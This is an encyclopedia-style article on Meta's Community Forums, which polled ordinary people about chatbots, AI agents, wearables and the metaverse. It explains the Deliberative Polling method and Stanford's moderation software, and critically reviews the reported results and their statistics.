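# Meta's Community Forums on generative AI and AI agents

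## Deliberative Polling and Meta's first forums in 2022

Community Forums are public consultations in which Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, collects opinions on difficult questions about its products and policies. The company pays for a sample of ordinary people to learn about a question, discuss it in small online groups and then give their views. The first forum, held in 2022, was about misleading climate change posts. Later ones have covered virtual reality, chatbots, wearable devices and AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a policy research company founded in the UK, worked on the early forums. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin leads with Alice Siu, has run the polling since the end of 2022.

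By June 2026 Meta listed six forums:

| Date | Subject | Countries | Participants | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Climate misinformation | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, United States | 257 | What should Meta do about climate posts that may mislead but make no checkable false claim? |
| December 2022 | Bullying and harassment in the metaverse | 32 countries | 6,488 | How far are platform owners responsible for protecting people in virtual spaces? |
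| October 2023 | Generative AI (chatbots) | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | What principles should guide how generative AI engages with users? |
| October 2024 | Generative AI (agents) | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | How should AI agents personalise what they do, and how should they and users interact? |
| November 2025 | AI agents (industry-wide) | India, United States | 503 | How should people use AI agents, and where do they see the most value? |
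| November 2025 | AI wearables | India, United States | 550 | How do expectations of privacy change as wearables spread, and who should set the rules? |

The participant numbers come from Meta. Other sources give somewhat different numbers, mainly because some count everyone with a place in a discussion room and others count only people who completed both surveys.

The numbering of the forums also varies. BIT counts the October 2023 forum as the third. Stanford, which was not a partner in the climate pilot, counts from the metaverse forum, so its "second" forum is the 2023 one and its "third" is the 2024 one. But in the headline of Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, "second" refers to the 2024 forum, which was the second on generative AI.

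### How a Deliberative Poll works

Five of the six forums used Deliberative Polling, a method that Fishkin developed in the late 1980s. An ordinary poll records what people think when the pollster reaches them, however little they know about the subject. Fishkin wanted to know what the same people would think if they could consider the subject with balanced information and a fair hearing for opposing arguments. The answer is hypothetical, since the rest of the population has not been through the exercise. An ordinary poll would better predict how a company's users will react to a new rule next month.

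Polling firms recruit a sample meant to resemble the target population, and participants are paid for their time. Before seeing any information, they fill in a survey, rating each proposal from 0 to 10 or answering "no opinion". They then receive text and video briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. They discuss the proposals in small groups and agree on questions for experts. Panels of experts with competing views answer these questions in plenary sessions. After the last plenary session, participants fill in the survey again.

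A control group completes both surveys but receives no briefing materials and joins no discussions. Researchers use it to estimate how much opinions would have changed anyway, for example because of the news or because answering a question once led people to think about it afterwards. They subtract the control group's change from the participants' change, a calculation called difference in differences. If support for a proposal rose by 12 points among participants and by 3 points in the control group, the estimated effect of the exercise would be 9 points.

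A citizens' assembly also brings a cross-section of people together to learn and discuss, but its members usually work towards joint recommendations, which they may write themselves. Participants in a Deliberative Poll don't have to agree on anything. They each privately answer survey questions about proposals that somebody else has written, so organisers can measure small shifts in opinion across thousands of people. The drawback is that the survey leaves out any new ideas a group comes up with during the discussion.

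### Small groups without a human moderator

In a traditional Deliberative Poll, a trained moderator sits with each group and keeps order without offering opinions. For Meta's forums, Stanford used its Online Deliberation Platform, video-meeting software that does most of this job using fixed rules. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, who all worked on the software, describe these rules in detail in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026).

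A group ideally has 8 to 15 members, whose microphones stay muted until they click a button to request a turn. If nobody is speaking, they can start at once. Otherwise they join a queue that everyone can see. Each turn lasts up to 45 seconds by default, and then the next person in the queue begins. Anyone may interrupt for 15 seconds, which pauses the speaker's clock. People mostly do this to report a sound problem or ask for clarification.

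After 20 seconds of silence, the software prompts the whole group to speak. It also sends a private prompt to anyone who has said nothing for a set period, typically three minutes. Some prompts include whichever argument from the briefing materials the group has discussed least. The software does not summarise the conversation or correct false statements, because Stanford's instructions to human moderators forbid both. Members decide when to move on from a proposal by voting, which requires at least two supporters and more than half of the responses. If they have not moved on by 120% of the allotted time, the software generally ends the discussion.

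The software detects incivility by transcribing the conversation as it happens, scoring the text for toxicity and checking it against a list of words for each language. A high score, a listed word or a participant's complaint of abuse triggers a poll of the group members not involved. The result goes to a human supervisor, who can message the offender, suspend their right to speak or remove them. The room has no human moderator, but people on the organising team watch many rooms at once and can step in.

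A reporter for the online magazine Democracy Technologies observed several rooms at the 2023 forum and saw problems with the format. Many participants did not realise they could end their 45-second turns early, so the group sat in silence until the time ran out. Some people kept their cameras off and ignored repeated prompts. The reporter still heard enough substantive discussion to think the format would last.

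Two randomised trials offer evidence on whether such flaws alter the results. In Finland, Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A trial in Nepal, which used audio only and had more technical difficulties, produced mostly similar results. Neither trial settles what people lose without the shared meals and coffee breaks of an in-person event, which Gelauff and colleagues acknowledge they have been unable to reproduce online.

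### The climate pilot

For its first trial, Meta worked with BIT to hold three online citizens' assemblies, rather than a Deliberative Poll, for 257 Facebook users from five countries. According to Meta's *Our Community Forum on Climate Misinformation*, the question was what the company should do about climate content that may mislead or confuse people but contains no false claim that fact-checkers could debunk. A post that casts general doubt on climate scientists would be one example.

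Over three days the participants heard from specialists on Meta's existing policies, climate misinformation and freedom of expression, talked in plenary sessions and small groups, and voted on four options for Meta: inform users, for instance with a warning or a label giving an authoritative fact; reduce the spread of such posts; prohibit them; or do nothing. According to BIT, informing users came first in all three assemblies and all five countries, and participants generally opposed reducing the spread of posts because they thought it would stifle discussion. American participants disagreed sharply about whether inaction or prohibition was the worst option, but people across the political spectrum accepted labels and links.

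BIT's published accounts give no vote totals. In its announcement of the pilot, BIT wrote that the assemblies wanted Meta to take some action to "curb the spread" of problematic climate content, but its fuller account shows that participants preferred to leave the posts in circulation with more information attached. BIT also acknowledged that some participants had trouble telling misleading content from demonstrably false content. Since the question depended on that distinction, some votes may have been about a different kind of post from the one Meta had in mind. The organisers also did not tell participants how well each option was likely to work.

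BIT and Meta mainly wanted to find out from the pilot whether strangers in different countries could discuss a hard policy question online at all, and they found the results on that point encouraging. BIT named deliberative polls among the formats to explore next.

### The metaverse forum

Meta's *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (November 2022) announced a forum of nearly 6,000 people from 32 countries, which took place that December. The subject was bullying and harassment in the metaverse, Meta's term for shared virtual-reality worlds such as its own Horizon Worlds. The forum focused on "members-only" spaces, which people enter by mutual consent and where they may expect privacy. Participants had to weigh that privacy against the platform owner's responsibility to protect people in those spaces.

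The forums were unusually large. Fourteen survey organisations recruited participants to represent social media users worldwide, with China as the main exception. Gelauff and colleagues count 7,863 people assigned to at least one discussion room and 19 languages, while Stanford's results announcement gives over 6,300 deliberators and 23 languages. Stanford's figure for deliberators fits the 6,342 participants who completed both surveys, which is the count to use for changes of opinion. It leaves out about a fifth of the people assigned to a room. The platform logged 19,060 hours in the rooms, or about two and a half hours per assigned person, although five hours were scheduled.

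The agenda had 56 proposals. *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab* reports how much participants supported the main proposals on members-only spaces. All but the first of these proposals concern spaces with repeated bullying or harassment.

| Proposal | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give platform owners access to video capture in members-only spaces | 59% | 71% |
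| Take action against the creators of the space | 57% | 67% |
| Make the space less visible to users | 53% | 63% |
| Require creators to take a course on moderation | 67% | 78% |
| Notify users of the problem when they enter | 76% | 85% |
| Stop creators from making money from the space | 49% | 54% |
| Ban creators from inviting more people | 43% | 49% |
| Ban creators from making more members-only spaces | 38% | 45% |
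| Remove the space | 39% | 43% |

Participants wanted Meta to act even in private spaces, and they preferred warnings and training to bans. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab describes the recommendations as "not punitive" and says that the sample declined to endorse the more severe punishments. This is true of removals and bans, although support for both rose during the forum. But by the end, a small majority supported cutting off creators' income.

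The percentages also make the change in a typical participant's view look larger than it was. Support for access to video capture rose by 12 points, but the average rating rose by less than half a point, from 6.81 to 7.25 on the ten-point scale. Many people must have shifted slightly, but enough to count as supporters, or formed an opinion for the first time. The announcement does not compare participants' changes with the control group's for each proposal, so the 12-point rise is not a measure of the effect of deliberation.

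Participants' scores on nine factual questions rose by about ten percentage points on average. At the end, 82% said they would recommend the event to Meta as a way to make decisions, and 79% were confident that Meta would take the results seriously. Meta later said the forum played a direct role in its decision to add "mute assist", a speech-detection tool for public virtual worlds. In mid-2023, soon after the results came out, the company committed to a similar process for generative AI, as Ovadya (2023) reported in *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It's Turning to AI*.

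### How opinions moved

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) compared the 6,342 participants in the metaverse forum with 6,101 controls on 71 survey questions, and 1,529 participants from the 2023 forum with 1,094 controls on 44 questions. The research team, from Stanford and Duke University, includes people who built the platform, so the study is not fully independent.

A group's average rating of a proposal can stay the same even when many people change their minds, for example if half the supporters become sceptics and as many sceptics become supporters. To detect such reshuffling, Goyal and colleagues used Kendall's τ. For every pair of respondents, they checked whether the one who rated a proposal higher in the first survey still did so in the second. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that swapped. It equals 1 when nobody changes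 places, even if everyone moves one point towards the proposal and the average changes.

In the 2022 data, the median τ across questions was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for controls, and it was lower for participants on 69 of the 71 questions. The 2023 medians were 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls. Deliberation reshuffled opinions very consistently, but by a modest amount. In 2022, about 62 in 100 pairs of participants kept their order, against 65 in 100 pairs of controls. Most of the reshuffling also occurred among controls, who had only answered the same survey twice. The additional reshuffling among participants may reflect reconsideration, as Goyal and colleagues suggest, though tired or careless answers after hours of online meetings would also lower τ.

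Disagreement, measured as the variance of the answers, fell slightly among the 2022 controls on nearly every question. Among participants it fell on 43 questions and rose on 28, so discussion brought people closer together on some proposals and moved them further apart on others. In 2023 it rose on only 4 of 44 questions. People who began with extreme views moderated them a little more after deliberating than controls did, but in 2022 the difference was tiny.

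The team could not match what people said in discussion to their later answers in either Meta data set, so they used *Shaping Our Future*, a 2021 event on the same platform with 617 participants from American colleges. They had a language model rate 6,232 statements from 116 group discussions, scoring each 0 for opposition to a proposal, 1 for neutrality or 2 for support. When a group's average score was one point higher, its members' opinion of the proposal rose by a further 1.6 points on the ten-point scale. Among members who had said nothing about the proposal, on average 28% of a group, it rose by a further 1.2 points. The link was stronger in groups that backed their statements with examples and anecdotes, but whether a group raised new ideas made no detectable difference.

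That event had no control group, and participants who spoke in favour may already have changed their minds while reading the briefing materials. But if people are influenced by what they hear in discussion, members of the same group will tend to change their views in the same direction. A forum with 6,342 participants then contains fewer than 6,342 independent judgements.

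## The 2023 forum on AI chatbots

In June 2023 Meta announced a forum on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* that companies like Meta already give their models values for judging their own output, and that these values should reflect viewpoints from throughout society. The forum took place on 28 and 29 October. It addressed how technology companies should develop AI chatbots, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*.

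Meta chose Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for the forum, all of which have large numbers of Meta users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) treats the event as four independent deliberations, because each country had its own sample and participants talked only to others from their country, in their own language.

The agenda had 38 proposals. Democracy Technologies reported that participants received a 50-page information pack. The sessions lasted about three hours each. On both days, participants met first in small groups and then in a plenary with six experts. The weekend's schedule allowed 3.8 hours in the small groups, or six minutes per proposal. Many people spent less time than that. Gelauff and colleagues count 3,243 hours for the 1,602 people with a place in a room, an average of about two hours each.

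### From 16,344 interviews to 1,545 participants

The polling company YouGov recruited the participants from its online panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys. It interviewed about 4,000 people in each country and asked whether they would be interested in a series of online discussions. A third said yes. YouGov invited 73% of them to the forum and placed the rest in the control group. Of those invited, 39% took part. The organisers had aimed for 200 participants per country and got nearly twice as many.

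| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Interested | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to the forum | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Assigned to the control group | 472 | 291 | 350 | 389 | 1,502 |
| Stayed in the control group | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |

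### Telling users that they are talking to a bot

One question was how often a chatbot should tell users that they are talking to a bot. Participants had to pick one answer, and no answer won a majority in any country. By the end, the most popular choice was a single notice when a user first registers, which 49% of Germans, 45% of Spaniards, 43% of Brazilians and 39% of Americans preferred. Americans had initially favoured a reminder with every response, but support for that fell from 34% to 19%. In Spain it fell from 22% to 6%. Support for periodic reminders rose in all four countries.

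Participants disagreed about how often they should receive notice, but in every country more than nine in ten wanted some kind of notice and at most 5% thought it unnecessary.

### Using past conversations

Participants rated three proposals for letting a chatbot use a person's past conversations to improve their experience. The proposals differed in whether the user is informed and can delete the record. The American results show why the control group matters. The midpoint of the rating scale is 5, and the last column is the difference in differences.

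| Use past conversations... | Participants in favour | Participants' average | Control average | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| even if the user is not informed | 43.7% → 34.0% | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.60 |
| if the user is informed | 67.2% → 74.5% | 6.87 → 6.96 | 7.18 → 7.27 | 0.00 |
| if the user is informed and can access and delete the history | 67.3% → 78.0% | 6.98 → 7.50 | 7.49 → 7.50 | +0.51 |

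Participants' average rating for using conversations without informing the user fell by 0.97 points. The control group, which took the survey twice but did not join the forum, lowered its average rating by 0.37 points. The difference is about 0.60 points, so more than a third of the participants' fall would probably have happened without the forum.

The share in favour of the proposal that only requires informing the user rose by seven points, but its average rating rose by just 0.09, the same as in the control group. This is mainly because fewer people answered "do not know" (down from 8.3% to 3.1%) or chose the midpoint. Opposition also rose slightly. Goyal and colleagues found a similar shift across the whole survey, with "no opinion" answers falling from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants and hardly changing among controls. The forum helped people make up their minds, but it didn't make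 Americans more favourable to this proposal on average.

The forum seemed to increase participants' support for letting users delete their history. Their average rose by 0.52 points, compared with 0.01 in the control group. However, participants had started half a point below the control group and ended level with it. If the initial gap was partly due to chance, it would have shrunk in the second survey even without the forum.

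Participants in the other countries had similar priorities. Support for using conversations without informing the user fell from 42% to 30% in Brazil, from 34% to 25% in Germany and from 45% to 38% in Spain. Support for using them with notice and the ability to delete ended at 83% in Brazil, 81% in Germany and 88% in Spain.

Jennifer Broxmeyer, then Meta's governance director, summarised the findings for the company in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*. She wrote that most participants accepted the use of past conversations if people are informed, and that the deliberations increased agreement. But support for the proposal that only requires informing users fell slightly in Brazil and Germany, and Spain was the only country where the average rose significantly more than in the control group. Her statement better fits the proposal that also includes deletion,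 since support for it rose in all four countries.

### Personalisation, offensive content and romance

The table gives the percentage of participants in favour of other proposals, before and after the forum.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use data such as online activity to personalise | 69.6 → 65.0 | 32.6 → 32.1 | 56.5 → 58.5 | 46.6 → 43.4 |
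| Do so with the user's permission | 83.9 → 83.2 | 58.6 → 58.4 | 71.6 → 79.6 | 67.7 → 70.6 |
| Be predictable and inoffensive by default | 66.0 → 73.3 | 60.9 → 65.5 | 68.4 → 66.0 | 62.8 → 67.1 |
| Let entertaining characters say things some find offensive | 52.4 → 45.7 | 37.5 → 44.8 | 42.5 → 49.2 | 45.1 → 52.7 |
| Let assistants say such things | 45.0 → 37.3 | 33.0 → 33.3 | 38.4 → 40.7 | 42.3 → 38.3 |
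| Be as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed | 27.2 → 23.6 | 17.1 → 14.8 | 18.0 → 18.8 | 23.4 → 18.7 |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 52.7 → 63.4 | 53.3 → 57.9 | 45.9 → 61.5 | 47.1 → 51.7 |
| Use the user's emotional cues, only if the user is informed | 64.1 → 68.0 | 67.0 → 76.3 | 57.8 → 69.2 | 54.8 → 61.3 |
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship | 72.5 → 78.2 | 77.7 → 77.8 | 69.5 → 76.6 | 67.6 → 72.8 |
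| Allow any use, including romance, if the user is informed | 37.6 → 37.7 | 25.7 → 37.2 | 30.1 → 37.2 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| Allow any legal use, whether or not the user is informed | 65.3 → 63.7 | 50.1 → 47.3 | 50.2 → 47.5 | 46.3 → 41.8 |

Permission made a large difference to views on personalisation. At the end of the forum, 32% of German participants favoured using people's online activity when the proposal did not mention permission, and 58% when it did. But between 57% and 65% of participants in each country also wanted chatbots to prioritise standardised responses that use no personal data. Chang and colleagues conclude that people accept personalisation if users have to allow it first. That is plausible, but participants rated each proposal separately and never had to choose between a standardised chatbot and a personalised one.

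Brazilians became less willing to allow offensive responses from chatbots that play entertaining characters, while Americans became more willing. Participants in all four countries were warier of offensive responses from assistants than from characters. Around 70% or more wanted users to control how predictable a chatbot is. In Germany, men were about 20 points more favourable than women to the proposals allowing offensive responses, and the discussions hardly narrowed the gap.

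Most participants accepted a chatbot that is as humanlike as possible if users know about it, and large majorities opposed one that doesn't tell them. Majorities in all four countries, from 56% in Germany and the United States to 71% in Brazil, would also let a chatbot use conversational tactics to get users to express their "deepest thoughts and feelings", if the aim is to offer support and the user is informed.

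The answers on romance depended heavily on the wording. Only 37–38% of participants in each country would let informed users do whatever they like with a chatbot, "including romantic relationships". Yet 64% of Brazilians and 42% of Americans would let people, informed or not, interact with chatbots in any legal way they desire. That proposal also permits legal romantic use but doesn't mention it. Some participants evidently did not think through what they were endorsing, even after a weekend of discussion.

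### Which changes deliberation can explain

A control group can show whether changes after deliberation result from the event or have some other cause. Chang and colleagues write that its main purpose is to "demonstrate" that the changes result from the event, and Ciesla's *Understanding Participation in Deliberative Polling* describes its purpose in the same way. The next table gives the estimated effects on the 0–10 scale for the proposals with the clearest or most interesting results. A dagger (†) marks a p-value below 0.05, and a double dagger (‡) one below 0.001. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if deliberation had no effect.

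| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use past conversations, user not informed | −1.15‡ | −0.46 | −0.49† | −0.60† |
| Use past conversations, user informed | 0.05 | −0.39 | 0.90‡ | 0.00 |
| Use past conversations, user informed and able to delete | 0.57† | 0.33 | 0.99‡ | 0.51† |
| Rely mainly on sources from the user's national organisations | 0.30 | 1.01‡ | 0.13 | 0.39 |
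| Use emotional cues, user informed | −0.01 | 0.62† | 0.61† | 0.15 |
| Be as humanlike as possible, user informed | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.70† | −0.30 |
| Allow any use, including romance, user informed | −0.35 | 0.60† | −0.08 | 0.11 |

Chang and colleagues made 144 such comparisons, covering 36 questions in four countries. Thirty had p-values below 0.05: eleven in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. They mention no correction for multiple comparisons. If deliberation had no effect, about seven of the 144 would fall below 0.05 by chance, so many of the thirty effects are probably real, but some of the weaker ones are probably due to chance.

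Four effects had p-values below 0.001 and would remain significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a standard method that limits the expected proportion of false findings, here to 5%. The published p-value ranges are too broad to tell which of the other 26 effects would. The tests also treat participants as independent, although people in the same discussion group influence one another, so the true p-values are probably somewhat higher.

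Agreement between countries is better evidence than a single low p-value, because the samples were separate. Deliberation appears to have made people more opposed to chatbots using past conversations without the user's knowledge, and more favourable when users are informed and can delete the record. Both effects were significant in three countries and in the same direction in Germany. Results found in only one country are less reliable. For example, the large German effect on national sources combines a rise of 0.48 points among participants with a fall of 0.53 in the control group, and nothing in the forum's design explains why the control group's views changed.

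German participants' average support for people using a chatbot in their relationships without telling the other person fell slightly, from 3.16 to 3.04. But the control group's average fell further, from 3.88 to 3.31, so the estimated effect of deliberation is a significant increase in support.

Attendance is a further problem for these comparisons. Goyal and colleagues say that YouGov assigned people to the forum or the control group at random, which should make the two groups alike. But 61% of the people invited to the forum did not come, while only 26% of controls dropped out. YouGov sent the second survey only to invitees who attended, so researchers can't compare everyone invited with everyone in the control group, which would have preserved the random assignment. Difference in differences allows for the two groups starting at different levels, but it assumes that they would have changed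 by the same amount without the forum.

The estimated effect was not significant for 114 of the 144 comparisons. Chang and colleagues argue that an unchanged opinion is also informative, because participants kept it after hearing the arguments against it.

The forum's most quoted finding has no published control comparison. The share of participants who thought AI has a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States, from 56.4% to 61.0% in Germany, from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain and from 77.6% to 81.7% in Brazil. Broxmeyer wrote that this view "increased through deliberations". Deliberation may have caused the increase, but the control group's views might have improved too. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3%, also without a published control comparison.

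Broxmeyer also wrote that participants' perspectives changed "by as much as 20.5%" on some questions. That figure matches a gain in knowledge: the share of Germans who knew what a chatbot "hallucination" is rose from 39.5% to 60.0%. No national figure for a proposal moved by more than about 16 points. Her statement that views often moved towards consensus is better supported. According to Goyal and colleagues, the variance of the answers fell by more than 10% on 20 of 44 questions among participants, and on 6 among controls.

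Kim, Dale and Tsoir later used the forum's data in *Rebuilding Trust?* to study whether taking part affected people's trust in one another and in Meta, which paid for the event.

### Do the results apply to whole populations?

Chang and colleagues describe the participants as "highly representative" and the results as "generalizable to the general population of each country". Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, an announcement from the research centre that houses the lab, uses the phrase "scientific samples". These are strong claims given that participants selected themselves three times, by joining a YouGov panel, saying they were interested in the discussions, and turning up.

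Only 9.4% of the people YouGov interviewed took part. The share would have been slightly higher if YouGov had not kept more than a quarter of the interested people for the control group. If it had invited them all and 39% had come, participation would have been about 13%. That would still leave out most of the public, including everybody who did not want to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

Stanford's defence rests partly on weighting. YouGov gave some participants' answers more weight so that the sample matched the population in age, gender and education, and in the United States also in race. This corrects for having too few young people, for example, but it does not help if those who came were unusually keen on technology. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. The published analysis does not compare this figure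 with national surveys, which would have been a useful check.

Weighting can also give a few participants a large influence on the results. The unweighted figures imply that 26 of the 336 Brazilian participants had no more than primary education, but they make up 21.7% of the sample in the comparison with the control group, apparently after weighting. There were even fewer such participants in the United States (about 11) and Spain (about 4). Chang and colleagues nevertheless report that the least educated Spaniards were 30–40 points less supportive than others of prioritising predictable responses, although four people are far too few to support a claim about that section of Spanish society.

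The other part of the defence compares participants' and controls' attitudes before the forum. The two groups differed significantly on three of the 36 questions in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States, about as many as chance would produce. In Germany they differed on 13. German participants were less favourable to romantic uses of chatbots, averaging 3.77 against the control group's 4.83. Chang and colleagues call the German differences small and point out that the two groups were on the same side of the scale. But the 1.1-point gap on romantic uses is larger than any effect of deliberation they found in Germany.

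YouGov drew both groups from people who had said they were interested, so even a perfect match would show only that those who came resembled other interested people. It would not answer the main objection, that interested people may have differed from the other two-thirds. Stanford may have the data to check this, because Chang and colleagues call YouGov's original interviews the "initial pre-survey". If those interviews included the proposals, the lab could compare the answers of the 5,476 interested people with those of the 10,868 others. It has not published such a comparison.

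If the forum did attract too many chatbot users, the published figures probably overstate how permissive the general public is, because non-users were generally more cautious where the two groups disagreed. In the United States, users were 20–30 points more supportive of letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romance, though gaps between users and non-users usually narrowed during the weekend. The majorities against humanlike chatbots that don't inform their users would probably be larger among the general public.

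## The forums on AI agents and AI glasses, 2024 and 2025

In October 2024, a year after the chatbot forum, Meta and Stanford held a forum on AI agents in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. A chatbot can use what it remembers from past conversations to give more relevant answers, and an agent can also act on it, for example by ordering the groceries its user usually buys. Participants discussed how agents should personalise what they do, how far they should act on their own initiative, and how agents and users should interact.

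According to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, 887 people took part. Chang and colleagues write in their April 2025 report on the forum that another 1,033 formed the control group. Each country again had its own sample and discussions, in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic. Countries averaged only 177 participants, fewer than half as many as in 2023. Even with perfectly random sampling, a result near 50% in a group of that size has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

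The agenda was also shorter. The small groups had three hours for 19 proposals, or more than nine minutes per proposal, compared with six in 2023. Gelauff and colleagues count 911 people with a place in a room and 1,851 hours of attendance, or about two hours per person.

It is less clear whom the participants represented. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* calls them representative samples of each country's general population, but its description of the data mentions representativeness only for gender. Meta describes the forum as a source of feedback from Meta's users, who differ greatly from the general population in countries where many people are not online. Large majorities of participants had already used AI, including nearly 70% in Turkey.

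### Consent, notice and control

As in 2023, support depended heavily on the conditions attached to a proposal. The table summarises the preferences that Stanford reported.

| Subject | Less popular | More popular |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remembering past behaviour and preferences | The agent does so by default, or asks only once | The user makes an active choice |
| Completing tasks | The agent works without showing the user what it does | The agent is open about what it does |
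| Producing an answer | The agent starts straight away | The agent first asks clarifying questions |
| Emotional cues and humanlike responses | The user does not know | The user knows |
| Help with the user's relationships | The other person does not know | The other person knows |
| Culture | One standard agent for everybody | An agent tailored to the culture or region |

Participants also wanted agents to remind users that they can personalise their experience, and wanted users to learn about AI before using it. According to Stanford CDDRL, men and women did not differ consistently in their ratings.

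The public summaries describe most of these preferences without before-and-after figures. They show which version of a proposal people liked better, but not whether a condition turned opposition into support or made a popular idea slightly more popular. The descriptions of support for agent memory also differ. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced in April 2025 that participants supported agents remembering their conversations, "especially if" transparency and user controls are in place. Meta later wrote that participants supported this "as long as" these are in place. The first wording suggests that many people would accept memory without safeguards, while the second makes safeguards a condition of their support.

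The 2023 results that Broxmeyer summarised fit the second wording better, since most participants accepted the use of past conversations only if users were informed. But those participants lived in other countries and were asked about chatbots, so their answers do not show what people in India or Nigeria thought about agents.

The lab also announced that participants favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues. Stanford CDDRL reports that they also preferred that users be told when an agent is doing so, which the lab's announcement leaves out. Most participants in 2023 likewise accepted humanlike chatbots only if users knew about them.

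After the discussions, fewer participants agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive, and more agreed that agents save companies time and help people to be creative. But agreement that people will feel less lonely with AI fell.

### Optimism about AI

Stanford asked participants in several forums whether AI has a positive impact on their lives. The measure combines answers about everyday life, work and personal life. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report on the American part of the 2025 glasses forum includes the results from 2024 and other years.

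| Country and year | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nigeria, 2024 | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| Turkey, 2024 | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| Saudi Arabia, 2024 | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| India, 2024 | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| South Africa, 2024 | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| United States, 2023 | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| United States, 2025 | 38.2% | 47.2% |

In the 2024 forum, participants from four of the five countries became much more optimistic, while South African participants' views hardly changed. As in 2023, Stanford gives no control-group figures for this question.

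The two American samples were 11.6 points apart before deliberation. Sampling error alone would rarely produce such a large gap. Americans may have become less favorable toward AI between 2023 and 2025, and different kinds of people may have agreed to take part. After deliberation the gap was 7.2 points, although the text of Stanford's report gives it as 9.7.

The share of Turkish participants who had used AI rose to 84% by the second survey. Stanford CDDRL interprets the rise in AI use across the forum as a sign that people wanted to learn more about the technology. Some participants may instead have realised during the discussions that a tool they already used was AI.

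### The industry-wide forum

In 2025 Stanford worked with several companies, rather than Meta alone, on a forum about AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* named four founding companies: Meta, the payments company PayPal, the software company Oracle, and Cohere, which develops AI models for businesses. Microsoft and the delivery company DoorDash joined before the forum began, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents*. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation that gathers public views on AI, advised the group.

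The companies had commercial reasons to take part. In its first announcement, Stanford said the forum would "improve product market fit" by showing the companies what users want from agents. Stanford also expected the forum to build trust with users and help the companies develop common standards.

According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from the United States and India took part in the November 2025 forum. Reviewers from universities and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. They included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for digital rights, and academics from Ashoka University and a technology institute in Jodhpur, both in India. Some reviewers also answered participants' questions as experts. This gave people outside the companies a say in what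 participants read and heard. However, the Collective Intelligence Project was not wholly independent, because it had also helped plan the forum.

Participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to these riskier uses with safeguards for privacy or user control, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* also reports that participants supported agents for repetitive tasks and consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

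This openness does not mean that people would let an agent make medical or financial decisions. If an agent prepares a bank transfer for the user to approve, the user still makes the decision. Approval protects only users who check what they are approving.

Participants in both countries preferred culturally tailored agents to standard ones, as people had in the 2024 forum. The 2025 forum added a question about how an agent should learn what suits a user, and participants wanted it to ask rather than guess from the user's location or language. Both results are compatible with a general wish for control, since a person who has moved abroad or belongs to a minority can correct an agent that asks.

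The announcements by Stanford and Meta give no percentages for any of these findings, so they do not show how many people changed their minds about risky tasks or how much difference the approval step made. They also do not separate American from Indian answers on risky tasks or compare participants with a control group. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab writes that participants expressed openness to riskier uses "in deliberation", which could refer to comments in the discussions or to answers in the final survey. Stanford has produced a separate overall summary of the results, and its announcement lists Alice Siu as the contact for a full briefing.

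### A survey made with the forum

The Collective Intelligence Project asked similar questions in the sixth round of its Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys about AI. It announced in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that it had developed this round closely with the industry-wide forum. The forum then drew on the round's results.

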